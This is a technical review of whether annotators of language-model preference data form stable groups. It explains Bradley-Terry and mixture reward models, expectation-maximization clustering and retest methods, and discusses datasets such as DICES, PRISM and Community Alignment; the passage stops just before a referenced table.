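# Do annotators of language model preference data fall into stable groups? Evidence from DICES, PRISM and Community Alignment

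## Background: preference data that record who gave each judgment

Preference data are human judgments about text from a language model. Most often, a person reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one, but they may instead score a reply on a scale or say whether it is safe. Developers use these judgments to steer what a model writes. The people who give the judgments are called annotators, though some papers use other names, such as "labelers" or "raters".

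Annotators often disagree. When a dataset records who gave each judgment, researchers can check whether the same people are repeatedly on the same side and whether they fall into separate groups. Mixture reward models rely on the assumption that such groups exist, but few datasets allow researchers to test it.

### From judgments to a reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sampled several summaries of each Reddit post and had annotators pick the better one in each pair. They then used these choices to train a reward model, a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward, instead of text. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the summarizing model so that its output received higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. OpenAI's *Training language models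 to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the same three steps to general requests. Its roughly 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two replies. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then

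P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to quit a job without another lined up. A blunt reply tells the user to find the next job first. A cautious reply discusses savings, health insurance and family, then leaves the decision to the user. If the reward model gives the blunt reply 1.5 and the cautious reply 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the blunt reply is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 percent. A difference of 3 would give about 95 percent, and a difference of 0 exactly 50 percent. Only the difference affects the prediction, so adding 10 to both rewards would not change it. Developers therefore have to set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set the average reward of their human-written reference summaries to 0.

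Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices annotators made. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen reply. If the blunt reply's reward is higher by 1, the penalty is 0.31 for an annotator who chose it and 1.31 for one who chose the cautious reply. If a hundred annotators split 73 to 27 in favour of the blunt reply, a difference of about 1 minimizes the total penalty. If they split 50 to 50, the best difference is 0. The difference in rewards for this pair therefore reflects only the share of annotators who chose each reply.

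The formula has no term for the annotator. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) makes this point about the standard training objective, which pools everyone's comparisons and drops the index identifying who made them. The result fits an average annotator who may not resemble any actual annotator.

### What an anonymous label leaves out

Most datasets would not support a finer analysis. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, each comparison was usually labelled by only one contractor, to save money. Where agreement could be measured, the contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. A different annotator would therefore have chosen the other reply in roughly a quarter of the comparisons, and the dataset does not record this disagreement. Careless contractors do not fully explain it, since the researchers on the summarization project also agreed with each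 other about 73 percent of the time on their own task.

HH, a dataset of comparisons for training a helpful and harmless assistant, has the same limitation on a larger scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists it with 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, one annotator per prompt, and no breakdown by annotator. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) identifies scarce information about annotators, including missing identifiers, as a gap in earlier datasets.

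Some preference datasets collect more than one label per item. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses two of them: MultiPref, with four annotators for each pair of replies, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. This many labels can show that people disagree, but only roughly. If a population is evenly divided between two replies, four annotators chosen at random will all pick the same one an eighth of the time. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, current practice is to train reward models to predict the majority label and to filter out or downweight the items with the most disagreement, so the resulting single reward does not show whether a judgment was contested.

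Even a hundred labels per item cannot show whether annotators have stable preferences if the labels are anonymous. Suppose a hundred annotators choose between a blunt reply and a cautious one on two items, the question about the job and a request for an opinion on a poem, and split 50 to 50 on both. The same fifty people may have chosen the blunt reply each time. Or only twenty-five of the fifty who chose it for the job question may have chosen it for the poem, along with twenty-five others. The totals are the same in both cases, but only the first shows a stable taste for bluntness. Telling them apart requires following individual annotators across items.

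Annotator identifiers also help to detect disagreement that does not come from differences in taste. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an annotator who supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. A substantial part of the apparent disagreement was associated with those missing labels. Without identifiers, one person's missing labels would have looked like a widespread difference of opinion.

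### Three explanations of an even split

At least three quite different populations could have produced the 50 to 50 split among the hundred annotators on the job question.

When everyone is unsure, each annotator finds the two replies about equally good and picks one more or less at random. In Bradley-Terry terms, each annotator has a reward difference of 0, and about half would change their answer if they judged the pair again. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioural research to distinguish between people who have no opinion but answer because the task requires it and people who form a preference on the spot. Someone forming a preference on the spot might choose one reply after thinking of a friend who quit and prospered, but the other on a day when the rent came to mind first. Annotators may also consider the replies tied or impossible to rank, and choose only because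 the interface requires a choice.

**Annotators differ by degree.** In this case, annotators have lasting tastes that form a continuum. Many lean slightly towards bluntness or caution, fewer lean strongly, and there are no gaps along the scale. An annotator with a reward difference of 0.5 in favour of the blunt reply would choose it about 62 percent of the time, and one with a difference of 2 would choose it about 88 percent of the time. If leanings towards caution balance these, the overall split is still 50 to 50.

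**Two groups hold opposite views.** Half the annotators have a difference of 3 in favour of the blunt reply and choose it 95 times in 100. The other half have the same difference in favour of the cautious reply. The groups might disagree about values, such as whether candour matters more than respect for the user's own decision. They might also have read the instructions differently, so that each group is consistent but answers a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive.

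Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two options cannot show which of these populations produced them. In their model, each annotator has a stable disposition towards each pair, which may include a tendency to give no strict preference, and the interface turns each such non-answer into a coin flip. The anonymous record then determines only the population's average leaning. An even split could come from a uniform population of undecided people, from a population stably divided in half, or from people who have no strict preference and choose only because they must. The amount of disagreement that would persist if the same people were asked again could be anywhere from zero to the maximum without changing the tally. Adding more anonymous annotators would only measure the same average more precisely.

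*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites an older distinction by Klaus Krippendorff between random variation, an unavoidable by-product of human coding, and systematic disagreement, which depends on features of the data or of the annotators. Uncertainty belongs under random variation. A continuum and a pair of opposed groups are both systematic, so evidence that disagreement is systematic does not yet favour groups. It is much easier to show that annotators differ reliably than that they form distinct groups. More than one explanation can also hold at once. A population might contain two camps and a large undecided middle, or hold firm views on politics and none on the tone of career advice.

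### What depends on the answer

When annotators split evenly on the job question, a developer can average their labels, fit a reward model to each person, or fit one to each group. The sensible choice depends on the population.

Averaging judgments works well when all the annotators are undecided between blunt and cautious replies. The reward difference of 0 is then correct for each annotator as well as for the population, and either reply will do. Personal reward models would mostly fit chance variation in the choices. Suppose an undecided annotator judges four pairs of these replies. The chance that the four choices split evenly is 6 in 16, so most such annotators will seem to prefer one style, and a model that does not allow for chance would infer a preference they do not have.

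If preferences vary along a continuum, the average is right only for people near the middle. There is then a case for a separate reward model for each person, provided each has given enough judgments to estimate one. Groups would be at best a convenience. If a developer divides annotators at 0, someone with a difference of 0.1 in favour of bluntness, who chooses the blunt reply 52 or 53 percent of the time, is grouped with someone who has a difference of 3. An annotator at 0.1 on the cautious side goes into the other group, despite making nearly the same choices as the first.

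Averaging is most harmful when annotators form two opposed groups. The model rates the replies equally, although no annotator does, and a chatbot that chose between them at random would give every user the unwelcome reply half the time. Training one reward function per group solves this and requires only a few choices from a new user. If the groups are of equal size and their members choose the reply their group prefers 95 percent of the time, a single choice identifies a user's group with 95 percent confidence, and a second choice that agrees with it raises this above 99 percent. A separate model for each user would have to learn that user's tastes from scratch, so group models need less data from each user, provided that the groups exist.

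Saravanan and colleagues frame the decision similarly, as a choice among removing noise, personalizing, and asking further or abstaining. They show that no procedure can choose reliably among these from anonymous forced choices alone, and add that disagreement may persist without being pluralism worth preserving. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* had already noted in 2022 that the average preference may be the wrong target where annotators disagree, for instance when a text disproportionately affects a minority whose judgments should count for more. It also suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups. A developer who wants to find such groups in the annotators' behaviour, rather than define them in advance, needs data that record the same people's judgments across many items.

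### Four datasets that keep the annotator's identity

Four public datasets record who gave each judgment, though their designs differ. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and asked annotators whether the chatbot's last reply was safe. The dataset has two parts with separate pools of annotators. In the larger part, DICES-990, each annotator saw some of the conversations, while in DICES-350 every annotator saw all of them.

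For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, who wrote their own prompts, received up to four replies from different language models, and placed each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a score from 1 to 100 under the annotator's pseudonymous identifier. Because the annotators wrote their own prompts, they hardly ever judged the same item.

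Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment partly to supply this overlap. Annotators in five countries chose the best of four replies, sometimes to prompts they wrote themselves and sometimes to prompts that many others also received.

Unlike in the other datasets, annotators in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) rated how harmful a user's prompt was, without seeing a model reply. The ratings are therefore not preference data in the strict sense, but every annotator rated every prompt, which is rare.

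| Dataset | Year | Annotators | What they judged | People per item | Judgments per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 2023 | 173 | Safety of a chatbot's last reply | 60–70 | About 417 conversations on average |
| DICES-350 | 2023 | 123 (104 after quality checks) | Safety of a chatbot's last reply | All annotators | 350 conversations |
| PRISM | 2024 | 1,500 | Quality of replies to their own prompts, scored 1–100 | Usually 1 | About 46 scored replies on average |
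| Community Alignment | 2026 | 3,603 | Best of four replies | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Median of 67 comparisons |
| PluriHarms | 2026 | 100 | Harmfulness of prompts, scored 0–100 | All annotators | 150 prompts |

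## Mixture reward models and the types they assume

A mixture reward model divides the population into a small number of types and gives each type its own reward function, whereas the standard model has one reward function for everyone. Each annotator belongs to exactly one type. Preference datasets do not record these types, so the training algorithm has to estimate the reward functions and each annotator's type together, using only the record of which response each annotator chose.

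### The likelihood

Let K be the number of types, rₖ the reward function of type k, and πₖ the share of the population that belongs to type k, so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose that in comparison j annotator i chose reply cᵢⱼ and rejected reply dᵢⱼ. If this annotator belongs to type k, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of their whole record as a product over their comparisons:

P(record of i | type k) = ∏ⱼ 1 / (1 + e^(−(rₖ(cᵢⱼ) − rₖ(dᵢⱼ))))

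Since the annotator's type is unknown, the model weights this product by the share of each type and adds up the results. Multiplying over all annotators gives the likelihood of the dataset:

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ 1 / (1 + e^(−(rₖ(cᵢⱼ) − rₖ(dᵢⱼ))))

Training adjusts the reward functions and shares to maximize L. With K = 1, L is the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood, and all annotators have the same reward function.

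The position of the sum is what makes annotator identifiers useful. It stands outside the product over an annotator's comparisons, so a single type has to account for everything that the annotator chose. In data without identifiers, the sum has to move inside, and each comparison gets a type of its own:

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ Pₖ(A over B)

Here Pₖ(A over B) is the chance that a member of type k prefers A to B. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to describe a population's pooled preferences. It shows that an ordinary reward model trained on unlimited pooled data fits this weighted average, not any one group's preferences.

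Suppose a dataset contains only comparisons between a blunt reply and a cautious one. Half the annotators are type A, who pick the cautious reply 80 percent of the time, and half are type B, who pick it 30 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to a reward difference of 1.39 in favour of caution for type A and 0.85 in favour of bluntness for type B. Together they pick the cautious reply 55 percent of the time, so a single reward model would learn a difference of 0.2 in favour of caution.

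The single model and the mixture fit this overall tally equally well but predict different behavior from individuals. If every annotator judges five pairs, the single model predicts that about 5 percent of annotators will pick the cautious reply every time. The mixture predicts 16.5 percent, nearly all of them from type A.

### Expectation-maximization

Expectation-maximization is a standard algorithm for data with a hidden variable, in this case each annotator's type. It starts from a guess, then alternates between using the current reward functions to estimate which type each annotator probably belongs to and using those estimates to train one reward model on each type's judgments.

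The expectation step holds the reward functions and shares fixed and applies Bayes' rule to each annotator:

P(type k | record of i) = πₖ P(record of i | type k) / Σₘ πₘ P(record of i | type m)

An annotator might pick the cautious reply in four of five comparisons. A type A annotator would produce this record with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.08192, and a type B annotator with probability 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.00567. If the two types are equally common, the annotator belongs to type A with probability 0.08192 / (0.08192 + 0.00567), or about 0.94.

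The maximization step then updates the shares and the reward functions. The new share of type A is the annotators' average probability of belonging to type A. Each reward model trains on everyone's comparisons, weighted by the probability that the annotator belongs to its type. The comparisons from the annotator above get a weight of 0.94 in training reward model A and 0.06 in training reward model B. The algorithm repeats both steps until the likelihood stops rising.

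This version uses soft assignment, because annotators can belong partly to several types. Under hard assignment, each annotator is assigned only to their most probable type, and only that type's reward model trains on their comparisons. The difference matters most for annotators whose type is least certain. The table shows both versions for four annotators who picked the cautious reply four, three, two and one times out of five.

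| Cautious choices out of five | Probability of type A | Hard assignment | Chance of a cautious choice next, soft | Chance of a cautious choice next, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | A | 77% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.61 | A | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.14 | B | 37% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.02 | B | 31% | 30% |

If these four people are the whole dataset, the two versions of the algorithm give different results. Hard assignment puts the annotators who made four and three cautious choices in type A, which gives type A a new rate of 7 in 10. The other two go to type B, with a rate of 3 in 10. Another round leaves the assignments unchanged, so the algorithm stops and returns these two types.

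Soft assignment moves the rates to 69 and 36 percent in the first round and to 65 and 39 percent in the second. They keep approaching each other until both reach 50 percent, because no pair of different types makes these four records more probable than a single type that chooses at random. Hard assignment found two clusters in the same records, even though the counts 4, 3, 2 and 1 are spread about as widely as one would expect from four people who tossed a coin for every choice.

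Different starting values for the reward models can also lead to different final clusters. Developers start the models slightly apart because, if two were identical, each annotator's record would be equally probable under both. Soft assignment would then give both models the same update, and they would never separate.

Developers also have to choose K. The likelihood of the training data is a poor guide, since adding a type never lowers the best likelihood the model can reach and usually raises it, until each annotator has a personal reward function. Developers can instead compare the held-out accuracy of models with different values of K. But several reward functions can be more accurate than one even if annotators vary continuously rather than falling into distinct types.

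### Five assumptions about annotators

The mixture likelihood describes a population correctly only if several things are true of the people in it.

1. **The population has few types.** The developer fixes their number in advance, and the model has no place for an annotator whose preferences match none of them. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, criticize methods with several reward models for this reason. Such methods assume a fixed and finite set of preference distributions, and new annotators may have preferences that appeared nowhere in the training data. Sun and colleagues instead let people's reward parameters come from a distribution that may be continuous.

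2. **Annotators keep the same type across topics.** Suppose someone picks the cautious reply four times in five on careers and once in five on politics. Judged on careers alone, this annotator belongs to type A with probability 0.94, and judged on politics alone, with probability 0.02. The mixture combines all ten choices and gives a probability of 0.20. It then predicts a cautious choice 40 percent of the time on either topic, which is far too low for careers and too high for politics. Sun and colleagues add that one person's preferences can shift over time, as the person gains experience or adapts their goals.

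3. **Annotators of the same type hardly differ from one another.** In the formula, they do not differ at all, and Sun and colleagues define a "human type" as a group of people who share the same reward model. Real people would never meet this condition exactly. Small departures do little harm, but the types lose their meaning if members of one type differ from each other about as much as they differ from members of another.

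4. **Types differ in what they value, and not only in how strictly they score or how firmly they choose.** General strictness cancels out of pairwise comparisons, because only the difference between two rewards matters. It does not cancel out of ratings or safety labels, where a mixture may separate people who give low scores from people who give high ones, even if they rank the replies identically. Comparisons have a similar problem with firmness. A mixture could place someone who leans slightly towards caution and someone who leans strongly towards it in different types, although both prefer the cautious reply. Chakraborty and colleagues themselves list expertise, training, quality control and ambiguous wording among the causes of disagreement, and none of these need involve a difference in values.

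5. **Each annotator has given enough judgments to be assigned to a type.** After five judgments, hard assignment puts about 6 percent of type A and 16 percent of type B in the wrong type, even if the algorithm has the correct rates of 80 and 30 percent. If the rates were 60 and 40 percent, it would misplace 32 percent of annotators after five judgments and still about 8 percent after fifty.

Expectation-maximization does not check any of this. Hard assignment in particular will usually return K reward functions, each with a list of members, whatever the population is like.

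### Synthetic annotators with planted groups

The simplest way to test a mixture model is to simulate annotators whose types are known. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulated two annotators who compared coffees served at various temperatures. One liked iced coffee and made 40 percent of the choices, while the other liked hot coffee and made 60 percent. The data did not record which annotator made each choice.

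The two annotators had strong but opposite preferences on many pairs, so their pooled choices were close to even. A model that assumed a single annotator could not represent this disagreement, and it gave high reward to lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked. The model failed because the two tastes belonged to different people. When Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one annotator who liked both temperature extremes, a reward model recovered both preferences.

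They repeated the test with text. One synthetic annotator was a language model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other was trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. For each of 32,768 pairs of sentences, they picked one annotator at random to choose between the two sentences. A language model tuned on these choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. Again, the problem disappeared when a single synthetic annotator favored both short and long sentences.

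For the coffee data, Dumoulin and colleagues also trained a mixture with two components, to match the two annotators they had simulated. They started both components from the same model and added a little random noise to set them apart. The mixture recovered the tastes for iced and hot coffee without annotator identifiers. This is consistent with the proof by Saravanan and colleagues that anonymous choices between two options cannot reveal the population behind them, because the coffee mixture had choices between many temperatures on one scale. It also assumed that there were exactly two annotators and that both followed the same known choice rule, which was true by design.

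The same approach failed on the sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues call discovering annotator clusters "a difficult and open problem", and they consider their method's need for the correct number of clusters in advance an important drawback. They suggest that a continuous variable might replace the discrete type, but they had not tried this. They also suggest recording annotator identifiers and training the model to predict each choice from both the identifier and the replies.

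Chakraborty and colleagues used annotator identifiers to assign each annotator to the reward model under which that person's choices are most probable. They then retrain each reward model on its own annotators' data. This is expectation-maximization with hard assignment, except that the assignment step ignores group sizes. Finally, they tune a language model to raise the expected reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. The method's name, MaxMin, refers to maximizing this minimum.

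Their case against a single reward model is partly mathematical. They prove a lower bound on the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of the reward model that would suit a particular group. With two groups, the bound is

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

where ε measures how far apart the two groups' choice probabilities are, η is the group's share of the population, and D limits the size of the numerical features that the reward model uses. For a group with a tenth of the population, the bound is nine times as high as for a group with nine tenths. Small and distinctive groups therefore lose the most.

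The proof assumes that the population consists of a finite number of groups, so it cannot show that such groups exist. To support this assumption, Chakraborty and colleagues cite work on demographic differences, including the DICES paper by Aroyo and colleagues, and write that such diversity "inevitably leads to natural sub-groups". This does not follow, because two demographic groups can have different averages while the people in each vary along a continuum and the two ranges largely overlap.

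In their smaller experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used film reviews from IMDb as prompts and chose the preferred texts by rule. They chose the text that a sentiment classifier scored as more positive for the majority group, which had 80 percent of the data, and the shorter text for the minority. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote positive but long texts when tuned with a single reward, and texts that were both positive and short when tuned with MaxMin.

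In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played the annotators, prompted to follow specified preferences. The experiment used three datasets, each with 60 training annotators split evenly between two groups, and fitted two reward models. After the fourth round, the algorithm had placed every annotator in the correct group in all three datasets.

They also trained single reward models on one of these datasets while varying the ratio between the two groups. The accuracy of these models on new comparisons shows how much a minority can lose:

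| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the single model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance. Most of the drop in accuracy has already occurred at 2 to 1, where the minority makes up a third of the annotators.

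The benefit for the tuned language model is harder to judge. GPT-4 compared the tuned model's answers with those of the original model, Tulu2-7B, on 50 prompts, judging once by each group's preferences. Averaged over both groups, the model tuned with MaxMin won 55 to 59 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Models tuned with a single reward on evenly split data won about 54 percent in each dataset. MaxMin's gain over a single reward was 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few prompts.

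MaxMin did 10 to 15 points better for the minority than single-reward models trained on 10:1 data. However, this comparison favors the mixture, which was fit to data with equal numbers from both groups. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators and judged the answers, so the results may depend on how it interprets the preferences in the prompts.

Planted groups are a sensible way to test an algorithm because the experimenters can check its answers, but they are not evidence that people come in groups. When GPT-4 simulates each annotator by following one of two sets of instructions, the experimenters have created two types that differ in what they value. Each simulated annotator keeps its type because its instructions stay the same, and the only variation within a group is whatever GPT-4 adds. Of the five assumptions, only the last, that each annotator has given enough judgments, could really have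 failed. Perfect recovery shows that the algorithm can find two types when there are two and K is set to 2. A test with a planted continuum would show what the algorithm returns when there are no types.

### Clusters of real annotators

Clusters can be useful even if the population has no types. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose them for practical reasons: tuning a language model for every individual may be impractical, and one person's comparisons may be too few to train on. Their method looks for the K reward functions that maximize

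Σᵢ maxₖ log P(record of i | type k)

This formula uses hard assignment, so it counts each annotator only under the reward function that best fits their choices. The developer has to choose K, the number of reward functions.

Park and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected reward people lose by getting a language model tuned for their cluster instead of one ideal for them. One part of the bound is estimation error, which rises with the number of clusters, K, because more reward functions have to be estimated from the same data, and falls as each person gives more judgments. Another part depends on how poorly a cluster's data represent its individual members, and this tends to fall as K rises and the clusters become more uniform. Choosing K therefore means balancing the two. If everyone had the same preferences, extra clusters would only add estimation error.

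This argument does not require gaps between the clusters. A developer could cut a continuum into ten pieces, and most people would be closer to the average of their own piece than to the average of the whole population. The theorem even assumes that people's reward parameters spread across every dimension of the space, which helps the algorithm learn features that all the reward functions share. Park and colleagues also offer an alternative without clusters, in which each person has their own weights on those features. The best K in their analysis is therefore a compromise that depends on how much data each person has given, and it need not equal the number of types in the population.

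In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) looked for clusters among real people. They used the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected with annotator identifiers. Forty annotators appeared in both the training and test data, and the comparison of reward models used 21 annotators.

Shashidhar and colleagues present the clustering objective of Park and colleagues, but in their own experiment they grouped annotators differently. They trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the comparisons to learn an embedding of 16 numbers for each annotator. They then used these embeddings to divide the annotators into two clusters, without giving a reason for choosing two, and trained a separate reward model for each cluster.

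The single reward model had a held-out accuracy of 52.1 percent, and the cluster models reached 53.2 and 52.7 percent. Shashidhar and colleagues conclude that the cluster models align better with their groups, but they report no error bars, and all three models are barely better than chance. The researchers on the original summarization project agreed with one another far more often than that. The models are therefore a poor basis for measuring how annotators differ, because they miss most of what annotators have in common.

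Even if the gains are not due to chance, they may not come from the clustering. The single model's score of 52.1 percent covers all 21 annotators, while each cluster model appears to have been tested only on its own cluster. If one cluster contained more consistent annotators or easier comparisons, its model would score higher without learning any distinctive preference.

The embeddings are also weak evidence of groups. Shashidhar and colleagues compared annotators by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The highest similarity they mention for the 16-number embeddings of the 21 annotators is 0.45. Two random lists of 16 numbers exceed this about 3.5 percent of the time, so about seven of the 210 pairs of annotators would exceed it by chance. In a separate run with all 40 annotators, the highest similarity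 was 0.68, which about one of the 780 pairs would exceed by chance.

When each of the 21 annotators is represented by an embedding of eight numbers, the highest similarity mentioned between two annotators is 0.80, but chance alone would produce about one pair above that level. None of the pairs singled out as especially similar with eight numbers is also singled out with 16. If the embeddings had captured lasting differences in taste, some of the same pairs would probably stand out in both.

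Shashidhar and colleagues call their work preliminary, and two simple checks would make it more informative. One is to score the single model separately on each cluster's judgments, so that it and the cluster models are tested on the same comparisons. The other is to split the annotators at random many times, train two reward models for each split, and count how often the gain is at least as large as the gain from splitting them by their embeddings.

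## What data can separate types from a continuum and from noise

A clustering algorithm returns groups of annotators even if the population has none. Researchers can get better evidence from three tests if a dataset has enough judgments from each annotator.

1. Persistence: do annotators agree with themselves, when they judge an item again, more often than they agree with one another?
2. Prediction: does knowing who the annotator is improve predictions of that person's judgments on new items?
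3. Discreteness: are there gaps between groups, with few annotators in between?

A population of undecided people fails the tests of persistence, prediction and discreteness. A continuum of tastes passes the first two but fails the third, and only a population of types should pass all three. A taste can also persist without predicting other choices. Someone might choose the blunt reply every time they see the question about quitting a job, yet that choice might not help predict which comment on a poem they would prefer. A personal or group reward model needs tastes that carry over to new items.

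### What a retest adds

The proof by Saravanan and colleagues that anonymous choices cannot separate noise from a stable split rests on three quantities for each pair of replies. They code a preference for one reply as +1, a preference for the other as −1, and the lack of a strict preference as 0, which the interface turns into a coin flip. The average response is μ. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between annotators in their own average responses, and α is the share of responses that are really 0. One label per person determines μ, but it only sets limits on the other two:

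α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If 70 percent of annotators choose the cautious reply, μ is 0.4. Persistent disagreement (τ) could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.84, and the share of responses that are coin flips between replies the annotator considers equal (α) could be as high as 60 percent. With an even split, either τ or α could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Retests reveal τ. An annotator who chooses the cautious reply with probability p will give two different answers on two independent occasions with probability 2p(1 − p). If annotators have different values of p, two different people will disagree more often than this on average. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

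τ = 2 × (disagreement between annotators − disagreement with oneself)

Suppose two randomly chosen annotators disagree on a pair of responses 50 percent of the time, and an annotator changes their answer on a retest 30 percent of the time. Persistent disagreement is then 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This number measures how much of the disagreement lasts, not how opinions are distributed among annotators. At least two different populations could produce these two rates of disagreement. In one, 40 percent of annotators would have fixed opinions, evenly divided between the two replies, and the other 60 percent would choose at random. In the other, two equal groups would prefer opposite replies, and each would choose its preferred reply 82 percent of the time.

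The formula also assumes that the second judgment is independent of the first, given the annotator's disposition. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it. If every annotator were undecided but 40 percent repeated their first answer from memory, only 30 percent would change their answer on the retest. The formula would again give 0.40, although nobody had a lasting preference. Changes of mind produce the opposite error, because an annotator who held one firm view in March and a different one in June looks like one who was guessing. A useful retest therefore comes late enough for annotators to forget the item but before their views change.

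Even an ideal retest cannot distinguish people who waver between two replies from people who consider them equal, because both give τ = 0. Saravanan and colleagues therefore add a "no preference" option, which measures α directly. They tested retests and this option together only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary labels per pair and up to 64 retests and 64 judgments that included the option. The two additions together reliably distinguished pairs that call for averaging from those that call for personalization and those that call for further questions, but neither was enough alone.

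Their mathematical guarantee requires far more data. For a developer to be 95 percent confident whether τ and α for one pair lie above or below chosen thresholds, it requires about 15,000 retests and 61,000 ordinary labels, assuming the true values are at least 0.1 from those thresholds. These are worst-case figures, but they explain why a realistic study would pool retests over many items and estimate an average.

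### Anonymous choices across many items

Without annotator identifiers, even comparisons between thousands of different replies may not distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a simple example. It represents each reply by a list of features and each annotator by a list of weights on those features, so that the reward is the weighted sum. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the opposite weights, the pooled choices split 50 to 50 on every possible pair, just as they would if nobody cared about any of the features.

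Offering three replies can distinguish two opposed groups from an undecided population. Suppose half the annotators assign rewards of −3, 0 and 3 to a blunt, a neutral and a cautious reply, and the other half assign 3, 0 and −3. Annotators would still split evenly between any two of these replies. But when they choose the best of all three, the neutral reply wins less than 5 percent of the time, because neither half ranks it first. In an undecided population, it would win a third of the time.

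Chidambaram and colleagues generalize this using a theorem from econometrics. With at least three options and one choice per person, data from an unlimited number of people would reveal the whole distribution of weights, whether it is discrete or continuous. The theorem requires that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that choices follow the three-option version of the Bradley-Terry rule, that the replies vary enough in their features, and that which replies people see does not depend on their tastes. Many varied pairwise comparisons from the same person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features and could be very large for a realistic reward model.

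One simulation tested the value of a third option. The simulated people had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each person made a single choice between descriptive phrases. A version of expectation-maximization trained a separate language model for each type it found. For the two opposite personalities, the best of these models were 51.5 and 55.0 percent accurate when people chose between two phrases, and 58.4 percent accurate for both when people chose among three. Models trained with the true personalities known reached 76 and 77 percent. The third option closed only part of the gap, and some of the gain may have come from the extra information in a choice among three.

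Mixture models can sometimes recover types from anonymous pairwise choices when the tastes are not exact opposites, as Dumoulin and colleagues' model did with the coffee drinkers. This is possible because the Bradley-Terry model constrains how one person's choices on different pairs relate to each other. Suppose that half the annotators give replies A, B and C rewards of 0, 2 and 4, while the other half are indifferent. The population then prefers B to A 69 percent of the time and C to B 69 percent of the time. A single Bradley-Terry annotator with these rates would prefer C to A 83 percent of the time, but the mixed population does so only 74 percent of the time, which is evidence of more than one reward function.

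This pattern is evidence of separate types only if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model. If all annotators had the same rewards of 0, 2 and 4 but guessed at random on half their comparisons, they would produce exactly the same percentages. Fitting a mixture model would then produce an indifferent type that does not exist, and collecting more anonymous data would not correct the error. Annotator identifiers would make the error obvious, because they would show that nobody is indifferent all the time.

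*Identifying Behavioral Types*, an economics paper by Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), makes weaker assumptions about how people choose. The analyst sees only the total share of choices each option receives and knows which options each type might choose. The analyst can recover the share of each type only if every type can be paired with a different option that it might choose, so there must be at least as many options as types. This allows at most two types for a choice between two replies and four for a choice among four, though repeated choices can relax the limit. Because the analysis assumes a finite set of types, it addresses how common the types are, not whether they exist.

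### Why persistence does not establish discreteness

Identifying the annotators solves these problems only if each person gives enough judgments. The population described earlier has two equally large types, one choosing the cautious reply 80 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In a continuous alternative, people's rates of cautious choice follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters 1.63 and 1.33, the curve has a single broad hump that peaks at about 65 percent, with no gaps.

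The two populations have the same average rate of 55 percent and the same variance, so they give the same result on a retest, and knowing the annotator helps in both. The table adds a third population in which everyone has a rate of 55 percent.

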